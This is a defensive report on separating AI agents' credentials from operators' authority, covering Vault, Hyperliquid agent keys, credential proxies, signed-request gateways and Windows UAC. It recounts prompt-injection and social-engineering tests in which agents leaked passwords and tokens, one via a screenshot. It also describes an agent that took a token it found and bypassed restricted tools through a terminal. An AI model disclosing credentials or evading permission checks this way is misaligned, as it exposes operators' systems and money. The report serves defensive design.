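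Vault Enterprise, the paid edition, can use up to three outside services at once and start with any one of them. HashiCorp advises choosing services that are unlikely to fail together, such as ones from two different cloud providers. Choosing share holders raises the same problem of independence.

### An audit log that can stop the server

Vault sends its log to audit devices, which can be files, network connections or the operating system's log. According to HashiCorp's *Audit devices*, an entry contains the full request and response with most of the text hashed, so a reader can see who used which path without learning the secrets. The server writes the entries itself, so an agent can't alter them as it could a transcript.

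Turning an audit device on or off requires the `sudo` capability, and HashiCorp's */sys/audit* adds that the request must come from the root namespace, the top level of the server. Few administrators need this permission. Someone who has it can turn off every device, and Vault then runs without an audit log, though existing entries remain. HashiCorp recommends an alert whenever the audit settings change or a root token is created or used.

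As long as at least one audit device is enabled, Vault won't complete a request that it can't log. Without this rule, an attacker could fill the log's disk and then read secrets unrecorded. But with it, a full disk can cut off every program that gets its secrets from Vault. HashiCorp's *Recover blocked audit devices* warns that the operator can't fix this by adding another device, because Vault can't process that request either. A root token doesn't help. Somebody has to sign in to the server and free some disk space, or restart the program that receives the log. The operator therefore needs a server login as part of the recovery material, and has to keep it from the agent, since whoever holds it may be able to delete the log.

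HashiCorp recommends two audit devices of different types, with at least one sending the log to another machine. If one device returns an error, Vault continues with the other. But if a write to one device never finishes, all requests hang even if the other device works, according to the older edition of HashiCorp's *Audit devices*. It describes this as unlikely with a local disk but possible over a network. An intruder on the server can't erase the remote copy, but sending the log over a network means that a network fault could stop Vault.

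Ordinary requests can also produce entries too big for the operating system's log. HashiCorp gives the example of listing a large number of certificates. Version 2.2.2, from November 2026, splits oversized entries into smaller pieces, according to HashiCorp's *Vault 2.x release notes* (2026).

Even so, an audit entry can be lost after Vault writes it successfully. In the forum thread *Vault file audit log availability behaviour*, a user removed all permissions from the audit file and then deleted it, and Vault kept answering requests. This is probably because Linux lets a program keep writing to a file it has already opened, even after someone deletes it. Anything in the deleted file is lost when the program closes it.

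Stopping when the log can't be written is easier to justify for a server full of secrets than for the shop's ticket system. After an unrecorded break-in, nobody could tell which passwords the intruder had read, and the company might have to replace them all. An outage from a full disk ends as soon as somebody frees space. But someone has to watch the disk and be on call, because every service that depends on Vault also depends on the log.

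### CVE-2025-5999: from administrator to root

In August 2025, HashiCorp's *HCSEC-2025-13* (2025) disclosed a flaw that let some Vault administrators grant root privileges they weren't supposed to have. It affected administrators who could write to the root namespace's identity endpoint, where Vault keeps its records of users and programs. They could normally assign any policy except root. Because Vault didn't check policy names thoroughly enough, they could give root privileges to their own token or someone else's for as long as that token remained valid.

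Yarden Porat of Cyata Security reported the flaw, which had been in Vault since version 0.10.4. HashiCorp fixed it in version 1.20.0 and in updates to older Enterprise versions. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists its severity as 7.2 out of 10 (high) in *CVE-2025-5999* (2025). CISA recorded no exploitation on the day of publication. An operator who suspects earlier misuse can search the audit log, where requests from an affected user show "root" among that user's policies.

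The flaw broke the separation among administrators. A company might let one team manage users and another control the audit log, and a member of the first team could have used the flaw to gain root privileges and switch the log off. An ordinary agent key gained no new power, because writing to the identity endpoint was always an administrative operation. Even without the flaw, someone who can assign any non-root policy can give themselves every administrative permission those policies contain.

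Vault 2.2.1, released in October 2026, fixed another flaw in which an alternative form of a policy name could lead to the root policy. By 7 October, HashiCorp had listed 13 security bulletins that year for Vault and related software, including one about a way to bypass rules that deny access. The two-key test depends on the server enforcing its rules correctly, so an operator has to install these fixes promptly. The server has to restart after each patch, and without automatic unsealing the operator has to find three share holders each time.

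## Hyperliquid: trading keys that cannot withdraw money

Hyperliquid, a cryptocurrency exchange that runs on its own blockchain, gives every customer the same fixed division of permissions, whereas Vault lets the operator write a separate policy for each agent. The customer uses a master key to control the account and its money, and to approve agent keys. Trading software can use an agent key to buy and sell, but not to withdraw money. Hyperliquid calls an agent key an "API wallet" or "agent wallet", although it holds no money.

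The split relies on digital signatures. Each key has a private part that signs messages and a public address that identifies the signer. The program sends the signed order but not the private part, whereas a program using a bearer token sends the token in every request, so anyone who reads one request can make more. But anyone who copies the private part from the program's machine can trade just as the program can.

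### From approval to revocation

Hyperliquid's *Nonces and API wallets* sets out the rules for agent keys. Chainstack's *Hyperliquid agent wallets and nonce state machine* (2026), from a company that runs blockchain servers, describes the path of a single order. An agent key goes through four stages:

1. **Approval.** The owner generates a new key, which has no access to anything yet. The master key then signs a message that approves the new key's address, and Hyperliquid records the approval.
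2. **Signing.** The trading program signs each order with the agent key. Hyperliquid works out the signer's address from the signature and checks which master account approved it. The signature also covers the account that the order is for, so nobody who handles the order on the way can redirect it to another account.
3. **Expiry.** An approval lasts 90 days by default, according to nktkas' *Agent wallets and vaults*, the guide to a third-party programming library. The owner can choose another date up to 180 days ahead.
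4. **Revocation.** The owner can revoke a key on Hyperliquid's website or approve a new key under the same name, which removes the old one. Hyperliquid may also drop a key when the account that approved it runs out of money.

Because Hyperliquid checks every signature itself, the trading program has no local permission file to edit. Chainstack's *Hyperliquid user signed actions* lists what an agent key can and cannot do, and Hyperliquid's *Exchange endpoint* adds two powers missing from that list:

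| Operation | Agent key | Master key |
|---|---|---|
| Place, change and cancel orders | Yes | Yes |
| Change leverage (how large a position the money in the account supports) | Yes | Yes |
| Move money between the account's own balances | Yes | Yes |
| Change how the account's balances back its trades | Yes | Yes |
| Send money to another user | No | Yes |
| Withdraw money from the exchange | No | Yes |
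| Approve another agent key | No | Yes |

The two extra powers, in the third and fourth rows, don't let an agent send money to anyone else. But they mean an owner can't protect savings by moving them to another balance in the same account, because the agent can move them back and trade with them.

Hyperliquid doesn't specify whether an agent key can deposit money into a vault, a trading account that other users can pay into. If it can, a thief with the key could deposit the owner's money into the thief's own vault, so an owner should test this with a small amount.

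An agent key cannot approve other keys, so a thief who steals one loses access when that key stops working. Without this ban, the thief could keep access by using each key to approve the next before it expired. The thief could also shut out the owner's software by approving a new key under the same name. The new keys still couldn't withdraw money, because all agent keys have the same permissions.

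### Why a retired key should stay retired

Each signed order contains a nonce, a number that a key may use only once. Without it, someone with a copy of an order to buy 10 ether could resubmit it repeatedly without stealing the key, and the account would buy another 10 ether each time. This is called a replay attack.

Hyperliquid stores a list of the 100 highest nonces each key has used. It accepts a new nonce if it isn't on the list and is higher than the lowest number there. If the list were just {5, 8, 9}, Hyperliquid would accept nonce 7 but refuse 8, which has been used, and 4, which is too low. Orders can therefore arrive slightly out of sequence and still be accepted, which matters to a program that sends thousands a second.

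Once a key expires or the owner revokes it, Hyperliquid may delete the key's list of nonces. If the owner later approves the same address again, the list could start empty, and an old order with nonce 8 would pass the check.

Suppose the agent buys 10 ether at noon on Monday, and the owner revokes its key at one o'clock and approves the same address again at two. Somebody who kept the noon order could then submit it a second time. If the order used the current time as its nonce, as Hyperliquid recommends, it would be useless after noon on Wednesday, because Hyperliquid refuses nonces more than two days old. Even so, Hyperliquid strongly advises using a new key, which is easy to generate, instead of approving an old address again.

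### How a bad trade moves money

A thief who has the agent key can take the owner's money without withdrawing it, by making the owner's account trade with the thief's. Suppose the owner's account holds $100,000, and the thief owns 30,000 units of a token that few people trade and normally sells for $1.

1. From their own account, the thief offers the tokens for sale at $3 each.
2. The thief uses the stolen key to buy all of them, so the owner pays $90,000 for tokens worth $30,000.
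3. The thief offers to buy the tokens back at $0.10 and uses the stolen key to accept. The owner receives $3,000.

The owner now has $13,000. The thief has gained $87,000, less trading fees, and can withdraw it with their own master key. In general, if the owner's account buys q tokens at a high price h and sells them at a low price l, it loses

q(h − l) = 30,000 × ($3 − $0.10) = $87,000.

The thief needs a market with few other traders. An exchange normally fills a purchase from the cheapest offers first, so in a busy market a thief using the stolen key would buy from other people at about $1 and gain little.

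An agent can also lose the money through its own trades, without any theft. With tenfold leverage, $10,000 supports a position of $100,000, and a 10% fall in price wipes out the $10,000. The agent key can set the leverage, within the exchange's limits for each coin, and place the order.

### The 3Commas leak of 2022

3Commas is an Estonian company whose bots traded in customers' accounts at exchanges such as Binance and KuCoin, using API keys the customers gave it. In October 2022, some customers found trades they hadn't made in a little-known token called DMG. The Block's *FTX API keys connected to 3Commas confirmed to have been exploited* quotes 3Commas denying any breach and blaming fake websites that had tricked users into giving up their keys.

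The trades resembled the example above. ChainCatcher, a cryptocurrency news site, reported that trading in DMG on the exchange FTX rose a thousandfold during the attack, while the coin's price moved by a factor of two to three. Attackers used other small coins on Binance US, where losses reached 1,053 ether, and on Bittrex, where they reached 301 ether.

On 28 December, an anonymous user published 100,000 keys taken from 3Commas, according to SiliconANGLE's *Crypto trading service 3Commas confirms massive API key leak from hack* (2022). The apparent attackers claimed to have released only a tenth of what they had, and 3Commas' chief executive confirmed the data was genuine. The company's *Notice on API data disclosure incident* acknowledges the earlier phishing explanation and warns that thieves may have used the keys for unauthorized trades, but doesn't give the number of leaked keys or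 the amount customers lost.

Other people's figures for the losses differ widely:

- 3Commas had confirmed at least $6 million in losses since October, according to CoinDesk's *Anonymous Twitter User Leaks 3Commas API Database* (2022). Users told CoinDesk that the total had since at least doubled.
- The investigator ZachXBT verified 44 victims who had lost $14.8 million between them, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *3Commas finally owns up to API key leak*. He thought many more people had lost money.
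- A group of traders claimed about $22 million.
- HAPI Labs, which investigates cryptocurrency thefts, estimated more than $27 million in January 2023, as ForkLog reported.

These figures probably count many of the same losses, so they can't be added together. The $14.8 million figure is the best supported because ZachXBT checked individual victims, but it is a minimum.

The courts haven't settled the amount. Bloomberg Law's *Consumers Revive Data Breach Suit Over Millions in Crypto Losses* (2026) describes a proposed class action in which the plaintiffs blame nearly $22 million in losses on 3Commas' negligence. The Ninth Circuit revived the case in March in *Freeman v. 3Commas Technologies OU* (2026), but decided only that a California court could hear it.

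The leaked keys may not all have been limited to trading. SiliconANGLE writes that a thief with such a key could "move currency" as well as trade. But a thief who could withdraw the money would have had little reason to trade DMG at distorted prices first. The trades are therefore good evidence that permission to trade was enough for theft, though they don't show what share of the losses happened this way.

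3Commas couldn't cancel the leaked keys itself, so it had to ask each exchange to revoke them and tell customers to create new ones. A Hyperliquid owner can revoke a stolen agent key directly, but that doesn't reverse trades already made with it.

### Limits that would reduce the loss

When an owner approves an agent key, Hyperliquid lets them set its name and expiry date. The approval has no field for permitted markets, order size, price or total spending. Each of these limits would block part of the theft in the example, but a thief could work around any one of them alone:

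| Limit | What it blocks | What a thief could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Approved markets only | Trades in a token with few other traders | Trade badly in busy markets |
| Maximum order size | One purchase of $90,000 | Send 90 purchases of $1,000 |
| Price within 1% of a reference | Paying $3 for a $1 token | Lose 1% on each of many trades |
| Total trading per day | Repeating the trade all day | Use the full allowance every day until the owner notices |

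A daily trading limit and a price limit work much better together. If the account may trade at most $5,000 a day at prices within 1% of the true value, a thief can take about $50 a day through bad prices, compared with $87,000 in a few minutes without limits. The price limit needs a reference price from outside the market being traded. If it used the last trade in DMG, the thief could move the reference price by trading.

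The limits would also block some honest trades. During a crash, if no buyer would pay within 1% of the reference price, the program couldn't sell and the owner would be stuck with a falling asset. Exempting sales would solve this, but it would also let a thief sell the owner's tokens for almost nothing.

Chainstack recommends putting the limits in a separate program that holds the agent key. The AI model proposes an order, and the program checks its market, size and price before signing it. These checks stop a mistaken or manipulated model from exceeding the limits, but they don't stop someone who steals the key, because Hyperliquid accepts any valid order signed with it. The limits would bind a thief only if the account itself enforced them.

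A simpler defense is to restrict where a key can be used from. Kraken, another exchange, tells customers to tie each key to the internet addresses of their trading system, and says this prevents almost all misuse of leaked keys. This restriction would probably have made most of the 3Commas keys useless to an outsider. It doesn't stop an attacker who manipulates the agent, because the orders still come from the right machine.

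### Session keys and small wallets

A smart-contract wallet can enforce a spending limit because its rules are a program on a blockchain. The owner can register a session key, a temporary key for an agent, and have the wallet check every payment made with it. If the daily limit is L and the agent has already spent s, the wallet allows a further payment a only when

s + a ≤ L.

With a daily limit of $100, a thief who uses the session key from Monday until the owner revokes it on Thursday can take at most $400. Sending the money away and overpaying for something both count toward the limit.

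Spending limits like this suit an agent that buys things better than one that trades. A trading program may turn over its whole balance several times a day without losing much, so a limit high enough to let it work would offer little protection. A limit on losses would fit better, such as blocking the key once the account's value has fallen by $2,000 in a day. But the account then has to value its tokens correctly, which is hard in the markets that thieves prefer.

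A session key may have only a time limit. AWS documents a way for users of Coinbase's wallets to let an AI agent sign transactions. The user chooses which wallets the agent can use and when the permission expires. Neither choice caps how much the agent can spend, so a user who includes a wallet holding $5,000 could lose all of it before the permission expires unless something else limits the agent.

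Avalanche, a blockchain platform, describes a simpler arrangement in which the agent has its own wallet and can spend only what the user transfers to it. The budget is $0.75 by default and $5 at most. The cap holds even if a thief copies the key, but the user must refill the wallet whenever the money runs out.

A Hyperliquid owner can similarly limit losses by opening a second master account and depositing only as much as the owner is willing to let the software lose. A sub-account is less reliable because an agent key approved by the master account can also sign for its sub-accounts.

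### Renewals, extra keys and the master key

Hyperliquid recommends a separate agent key for each trading process. Each order carries a nonce, a number that a key can use only once, so if two processes share a key and choose the same nonce, Hyperliquid will refuse one of their orders. Chainstack demonstrated the problem with six workers that read the same clock and all produced the same nonce. A shared counter fixed it, but separate keys also let the owner revoke one process's access without stopping the others.

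An account can have one unnamed agent key and three named ones, plus two more for each sub-account. With the default expiry, four keys need about 16 approvals a year, each signed by the master key. If the owner forgets an approval, the program can no longer cancel its orders, which may stay open while prices change.

Hyperliquid offers some protection against this with scheduled cancellation. The program sets a time for the exchange to cancel all the program's open orders and keeps postponing that time while it is working. If the program loses access, the exchange cancels the orders when that time arrives. Scheduled cancellation doesn't close positions the account already holds, so the owner can still lose money on those.

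Because approvals are frequent, owners are tempted to keep the master key on the trading server. The sample script in Chainstack's *Hyperliquid* reads the master key from one file and saves the new agent key to another in the same folder, although the guide advises storing them separately. An agent that can read files on that server can take the master key, much as the PocketOS agent took the token it found.

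*Hyperliquid agent wallets*, a guide from the wallet software company Dynamic, warns developers never to save the master key. The guide's server program loads the key into memory to approve an agent and then discards it. This leaves no file to steal, but someone who takes over the program may be able to make it load the key again. Approving agent keys from a separate device avoids this, but someone must then do it by hand every few months.

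## Permission servers outside the agent's machine

A Hyperliquid owner can keep the master key on a separate device, but the trading program still holds an agent key that a thief can copy. Other designs move the agent's credential, the policy that limits its use, or both out of its reach, to another computer or a chip that the agent can't alter.

Tests at Okta, a company that sells identity software, show why an operator might want this. Kirk and Daly (2026), in *Phishing the agent*, tried to extract credentials from agents built with OpenClaw, an open-source agent program. They ran it on several models and used both social engineering and prompt injection. Three of the agents disclosed secrets in quite different ways:

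- One agent ran on dolphin-mistral:7b, a model designed to work without the usual safety restrictions. Its only task was to fill in an inquiry form for a fictitious pie business. It put its passwords, API keys and GitHub tokens in the email field.
- Another agent supplied the long-lived token for a test Gmail account when asked, then immediately warned that the user should revoke it.
- An agent using Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed to display a token on the computer's screen but not in the chat. The testers reset the agent, which erased its memory of doing so, and asked for a screenshot. The agent posted the screenshot, token included, in the chat.

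Other agents refused, including one based on Claude that acknowledged it had live credentials but wouldn't write code that exposed them. Kirk and Daly give no trial counts or success rates, so the tests show that agents can disclose credentials but not how often they do. The work lasted several months, according to SC Media, but it was exploratory. Kirk says in IT Brew's *How Okta exposed open source AI agents’ security flaws* that the team "just started playing around with OpenClaw". The screenshot test also assumed that the attacker had already taken over the chat account that controlled the agent, and that the agent had full access to the computer. Okta has a commercial interest in the remedy it recommends, but the basic argument for it, that an agent can't disclose a credential it never had, doesn't depend on a failure rate.

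### Credential proxies and the confused deputy

A credential proxy receives the agent's requests, adds the credential and forwards them. *Caging the Agents* (2026), a design for healthcare, runs one in a separate container beside each agent. The agent sends requests for Anthropic's API to a local address, and the proxy adds the API key, contacts Anthropic and returns the answer. This removes the need to store keys where an audit of the organization's agents had found them: in startup scripts, project folders and configuration files that any user could read.

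Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, tested a proxy of this kind sold by their employer, Corvic. A program in the agent's environment successfully sent requests to GitHub without holding a GitHub credential. The researchers didn't find the credential in environment variables, common file locations, or replies from three websites that repeat back whatever they receive. All 16 checks gave the expected result, but the researchers didn't test redirects, which might carry a credential to another site. A second connection, to an economic data service, failed because its configuration put the key in the wrong part of the request.

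Hiding a key from an agent doesn't reduce the key's permissions. If PocketOS had put its Railway token behind a proxy that attached it to every request for Railway's API, the agent couldn't have found the token in a file. But it could still have sent `volumeDelete` to the proxy, which would have added the token, and Railway would have deleted the volume. Kenney and colleagues' risk scores, which are judgments rather than measurements, reflect this limit. The proxy cuts the score for a secret pasted into a prompt from 25 to 4, but the score for an overly powerful connection only from 20 to 15.

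Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, makes the same objection in Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents*, an interview. A proxy that adds credentials to any request is a confused deputy, he argues, and it concentrates authority in one place. He still recommends proxies, with additional controls:

- **An identity for each agent.** The proxy can then let the support agent pay refunds and refuse the same request from the deployment agent. Separate credentials for each agent also keep their actions distinct in the outside service's logs.
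- **A list of permitted destinations.** This stops the agent from sending the customer list to a stranger's server. It wouldn't have saved PocketOS, because domain changes and volume deletions both go to Railway. A request to a permitted site can also carry stolen data in its web address.
- **Short-lived credentials.** As with the model providers' short-lived tokens, these limit how long a thief has access, but not what a manipulated agent can request.

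Thakker acknowledges that a hijacked agent can still misuse access it legitimately has. To prevent the PocketOS deletion, the proxy would have had to check the operation as well as the destination. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) proposes a local broker that checks both. The agent asks for a specific action instead of a key, and the broker accepts only web requests that fit a set format. The paper describes a prototype and a plan for evaluating it.

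Concentrated authority is harder to fix, because anyone who takes over the proxy can use every credential in it. Thakker warns that putting the vault on the same machine as the agent only moves the secret. The operator should also keep admin keys out of any proxy that agents use, because a proxy holding those keys could fail the two-key test in the same way as the export tool in the ticket example.

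### aiAuthZ: tying tool requests to a signed message

A proxy that checks operations may also need to know who asked for them. The shop's owner may be allowed to export the customer list while a temporary employee is not, and whoever writes a ticket can claim to speak for either. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway, a server that tool requests pass through. The gateway links each request to a signed message from a person. It runs on a machine for which the agent has no credentials, and it stores the policy and users' keys there.

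When an employee asks the support agent to look up an order, the process is:

1. The employee's software signs the message with a secret key that the employee shares with the gateway. The signature covers the user, the session, a hash of the text, the time and a single-use number.
2. The gateway checks the signature. By default it rejects a message whose timestamp is more than 300 seconds off, and it rejects any number it has already received. It then records the employee as the session's active user and issues a receipt, a QR code that usually survives screenshots and image compression.
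3. The agent requests the order lookup and includes the identifiers of the session and the message.
4. The gateway checks that the employee's role permits this tool, that the arguments (such as file names, web addresses and recipients) are acceptable, and that the agent is within its rate limit.
5. The gateway adds the decision to its audit log.
6. It answers "allow" or "deny", with a reason. By default, the agent's own software then runs the tool. The gateway can also make the call itself, adding the credential only after it has approved the request.

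The receipt shows that the gateway accepted a message, not that it later allowed a particular tool request. Evidence of the latter is in the audit log. If rₙ is the content of entry n and H is a hash function, the entry's hash is

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, n, rₙ).

Changing entry 5 changes its hash, which then no longer matches the one used to compute entry 6's hash. Someone with full control of the database could recompute every hash from entry 5 onwards, so the operator has to keep a copy of the latest hash outside the database.

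A ticket that falsely claims the owner's approval doesn't change the active user. But if the owner asks the agent to read that ticket, an instruction injected into it runs with the owner's role, restricted only by the limits on arguments and rates. An owner is therefore safer doing routine work under a role with fewer permissions. The scheme also assumes that users keep their signing keys secret, so anyone who signs messages on the agent's machine must store the key where the agent can't read it.

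Kodathala tested 15 models on eight attacks adapted from Agents of Chaos, a study in which 20 researchers spent two weeks interacting with live agents. Each model faced each attack five times, and a single dangerous tool request counted as an attempt. Among the 14 models with complete results, refusal rates ranged from 38% to 100%. The most expensive model, Opus 4.8, refused half the attacks. Models attempted the attack in 44 of the 116 model-attack combinations, and the gateway's policy blocked all 44.

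That result was almost guaranteed, as Kodathala acknowledges, because the test gave every caller a non-owner role and the policy reserved the dangerous tools for owners. A comparison on nine cases in the same study gives better evidence that the signatures matter. The full design blocked all nine, a version with argument rules but no user signatures blocked four, and a version with only delegation tokens blocked none. Kodathala wrote the two weaker versions as simplified imitations of published systems, and the system imitated by the second is meant to run alongside a separate policy engine. The comparison supports combining the two kinds of check, but it doesn't show that aiAuthZ outperforms either original system.

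Kodathala also used the banking tasks in AgentDojo, a public benchmark for prompt injection, with two models and 20 task-attack pairs in each condition. No attack succeeded even without a defense. With spotlighting, a defense that marks untrusted text for the model, two attacks succeeded on one model. With aiAuthZ, no attack succeeded, and the gateway blocked seven requests that served the attacker. It also blocked a legitimate first payment to a new recipient, and both models completed 80% of normal tasks instead of 100%. The gateway used a list of approved payees to block these requests, so the test isn't evidence that the signatures work.

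The gateway added at most 0.03 milliseconds to a decision, while a model call took between 1.1 and 12.5 seconds. The 0.03 milliseconds includes the gateway's processing but not the network trip to another machine.

The design fails if the agent can act without going through the gateway. Kodathala tried two agent programs with their built-in shell, file and web tools switched on, and the model used those tools without contacting the gateway. The PocketOS agent could similarly ignore Railway's list of tools because it had a terminal. Kodathala supplies a program that detects overlapping tools and suggests a network whose only exit is the gateway. The strongest remedy is to keep all credentials on the gateway, so other tools have none to use. Even then, an agent can combine permitted requests into a harmful result, and an attacker who takes over the gateway defeats the design.

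### Agent Authenticator: keys in a chip and approvals on a phone

In aiAuthZ, the gateway has a copy of each user's signing key, so whoever runs it could forge a user's message. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) proposes a design without shared secrets, based on passkeys, the keys that replace passwords on phones and laptops. The agent has a different private key for each service, kept in secure hardware, such as a laptop's security chip, which signs requests without releasing the key. A separate program, the authenticator, controls this hardware, and the agent can only ask the authenticator for a signature.

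First, a person uses their own passkey to sign a mandate, a statement of what the agent may do. For the deployment agent, the mandate might allow it to push code to one repository until Friday and require a new approval each time it publishes a package. A push then takes three steps:

1. The agent asks to push. The software that runs the agent, not the model, tells the authenticator which service is at the other end of the connection. A manipulated model therefore can't obtain a signature meant for GitHub and use it on an impostor's site.
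2. The authenticator checks the mandate, and the chip signs the action together with a fresh random value from the service.
3. The service checks the signature and the mandate, then issues a short-lived token that works only with the agent's key.

To publish a package, the agent also needs a person's approval. The authenticator sends a summary of the action to the person's phone, and the person's passkey signs that exact action, so the agent can't reuse the approval for another package. The passkey serves as the admin key, and the agent's machine never has to hold it.

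The authenticator also signs a record of every action it permits or refuses. Each record includes the agent, the person whose mandate applied and the outcome. The authenticator chains the records by hash, much as aiAuthZ does. Each signed request carries the latest hash, so the services hold evidence that can't be erased by somebody who controls the agent's machine. File edits and other local actions that need no credential leave weaker evidence, because the agent's software reports them.

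All of this is a proposal, and Ganesan hasn't built a full version and reports no measurements of speed, security or ease of use. Ganesan judges that the design would have blocked three of five real incidents and limited the other two. One of the five was a 2025 attack through malicious versions of the software package Nx, which collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines. With hardware keys, the attackers would have had no credential files to copy.

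But most desktop operating systems can't prove to the chip which program requested a signature. The authenticator tries to sign only for programs it started, but someone with administrator rights could defeat that check. The chip prevents a thief from copying the key, but malicious software may still be able to use the key on that machine. Actions that need approval on the phone are better protected.

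### Three arrangements and seven requirements

Operators can already deploy some simpler arrangements. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews 89 sources, proposes seven requirements and rates three arrangements against them. The first is an MCP tool server that uses OAuth within one company. The second is Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service that runs agents under AWS roles. The third, in which an agent at one company delegates work to an agent at another, is hypothetical because the researchers found no documented example.

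| Requirement | MCP with OAuth | Bedrock Agents | Two companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace every action through a verified chain to a person | Partial | Substantial | None |
| State exactly what authority someone delegated | Substantial | Partial | None |
| Never widen authority when passing it on | None | None | None |
| Limit what an agent can learn by combining sources | None | None | None |
| End authority when the task ends | Substantial | Substantial | None |
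| Check each tool call outside the model | Substantial | Substantial | None |
| Keep a tamper-resistant log that identifies the person | Partial | Substantial | None |

The ratings are based on documentation, not tests, and some are generous. Bedrock is rated "substantial" for tracing actions because every call can be traced to a role, even though the trace doesn't identify the person who requested the work.

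In all three arrangements, the credential passed between components doesn't describe the task. Surapani and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to summarize invoices. An email in the inbox contains an instruction to make a payment, and the agent passes that instruction to a finance agent without mentioning that the user only wanted a summary. The finance agent has a valid credential, so the payment service accepts the request. Bedrock has the same weakness, since a helper agent works under permissions attached to a role rather than narrower permissions for the task.

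No mechanism in the review limits what an agent may learn by combining sources it can read separately. An assistant with access to a calendar, a location history and an inbox might work out a relationship that none of them reveals alone.

Agents' actions are hard to audit because each component usually keeps its own log, and companies that work together have no common way to match their entries. Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 survey in which only 28% of organizations could trace agents' actions to a responsible person across all their systems, though they caution that such surveys can be biased. Signatures only partly solve this, because a signed request proves that somebody's key approved a task but not that the person intended everything the agent did next. Ganesan's phone approvals are better evidence of intent because the person signs one specific action.

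Moving the check further from the agent can also remove information that the decision needs. Suppose a user asks for a summary of the week's meetings, and an invitation contains an instruction to email salary data to an outsider. A gateway at the email service receives a valid token and an external address. Without more information, it must either refuse all external email or allow this message too. A check close to the agent can consider that the instruction came from an invitation, but the agent may be able to bypass it. Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend using both checks.

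### Delay, outages, approvals and static keys

Surapani and colleagues estimate that a fuller check, which examines the task, the chain of delegation and the source of each argument, may take tens to hundreds of milliseconds, compared with 0.03 milliseconds for aiAuthZ. At 100 milliseconds per call, an agent that makes 200 calls would wait 20 seconds. That delay matters little in an hour-long coding job, but a customer waiting for a reply might notice it.

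An agent that can reach its tools only through a gateway stops working when the gateway fails. Running several copies of the gateway helps, but copies of aiAuthZ must share one list of used numbers. Otherwise an attacker could replay a message to a copy that hadn't received it. As with Vault, the operator also needs a separate login for repairs.

People have to maintain the policy and answer approval requests. With a strict payee list, somebody must add every new supplier before the agent can pay it. Ganesan limits phone approvals to actions named in the mandate. He acknowledges that approval fatigue remains a risk and that nobody has studied how carefully people would read these requests.

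Many services also don't support the safer kinds of credential. Ganesan cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, in which 53% relied on static API keys or personal access tokens and only 8.5% used OAuth. Thakker says a proxy is the only way to keep the key out of the agent when a service accepts only static keys. Agent Authenticator also uses a broker as a fallback for older services. The service still accepts every operation the key allows, so the proxy or broker must enforce any narrower limits.

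## Windows: ordinary and administrator rights for one person

A gateway on another machine keeps the operator's authority and the agent's on separate computers. Windows is meant to separate ordinary and administrator rights for one person on one computer. That person does everyday work with limited rights and approves the use of administrator rights when a task needs them. People have used this arrangement since 2007, far longer than anyone has run AI agents, so it gives some evidence on whether they will tolerate the separation.

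Johansson wrote in *The Long-Term Impact of User Account Control* that more than 90% of Windows users ran with administrator rights before 2007, so malware that got into any of their programs controlled the whole computer. Windows did offer standard accounts, which can't install software for everyone or turn off the firewall, but they were awkward to use. Johansson used one on Windows XP and found that a traveler couldn't even change the time zone. Microsoft explains that standard users had to log off or enter an administrator's credentials through the RunAs command to do anything administrative.

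Many applications also failed without administrator rights. *A Black Box Tracing Technique to Identify Causes of Least Privilege Incompatibilities* (Chen, Dunagan and colleagues, 2005) describes a tool that traced a running application to find why it needed those rights. A developer could then fix the application, or an administrator could change one local policy instead of giving the user control of the computer.

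### User Account Control: two tokens for one account

Microsoft introduced User Account Control (UAC) with Windows Vista. Vista's setup still created an administrator account, but UAC limited what that account could do at any given time.

It relies on access tokens. In Windows, an access token is a record attached to each running program that lists the user's groups and privileges. Unlike a bearer token, it isn't a secret that a program sends to prove who it is. UAC works in four steps:

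1. An administrator signs in, and Windows creates two tokens. The full token carries all of the administrator's rights. The filtered token leaves out membership of the Administrators group and certain privileges.
2. Ordinary programs run with the filtered token. To an application, the administrator then looks like a standard user, according to Microsoft's *UAC distilled*.
3. When a program needs administrator rights, Windows shows a prompt.
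4. If the person agrees, Windows starts the program with the full token. This is called elevation. A program that is already running can't elevate itself, so it has to ask Windows to start a new one.

Microsoft's *How User Account Control works* describes two kinds of prompt. An administrator normally gets a consent prompt and clicks Yes, while a standard user gets a credential prompt and has to enter an administrator's credentials. An organization can require its administrators to enter credentials too. Windows checks who published the program and colors the prompt to indicate the risk.

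The filtered token resembles an agent key, and the full token resembles an admin key. But the person already has the rights in both, and when Windows shows a consent prompt, one click runs the program with the full token.

### Why UAC is not a security boundary

Microsoft commits to fixing any reported way to bypass what it calls a security boundary, but it doesn't make that promise for UAC. Brink's Windows forum tutorial, *Enable or Disable Administrator Protection for Admin Approval Mode in Windows 11*, quotes a description of UAC as "more of a defense-in-depth feature", meaning an extra obstacle an attacker may still get past. Microsoft has not always treated ways around UAC as vulnerabilities, according to IlSoftware.it's *Protezione amministratore di Windows 11 non così sicura*.

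The main weakness is that both tokens belong to the same account and share its profile, which contains the user's folders and personal settings. An ordinary program can write data to the profile that an elevated program may later read.

Suppose a backup tool reads its helper program's location from the profile. Malware running with the filtered token changes that location to its own file. The next time the person approves the backup tool, the tool starts the malware with administrator rights. The prompt correctly names the backup tool, so even a careful reader would click Yes. The tool is a confused deputy, like the compiler at Tymshare.

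The test from the ticket example gives the same answer. Let U be permission to write to the user's profile and A be permission to perform administrative operations. The malware starts with {U}. An elevated program trusts something in the profile, so the first round adds A, giving the malware {U, A}.

Windows 7 reduced the number of UAC prompts by elevating some programs automatically, but IlSoftware.it notes that this also gave malware more ways to gain administrator rights silently.

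### How 45 people used UAC

Motiee, Hawkey and Beznosov presented a study of UAC in 2010 at SOUPS, a conference on usable security. They conducted a user study and interviews to learn how 45 users of Windows Vista and Windows 7 worked with accounts and prompts. All 45 used an administrator account, and 31 (69%) did not use UAC prompts correctly.

Few participants had weighed security against convenience, and 91% did not know the benefits of a standard account or the risks of an administrator account. They did know that standard accounts were restrictive. Many had probably kept the account that Windows created during setup.

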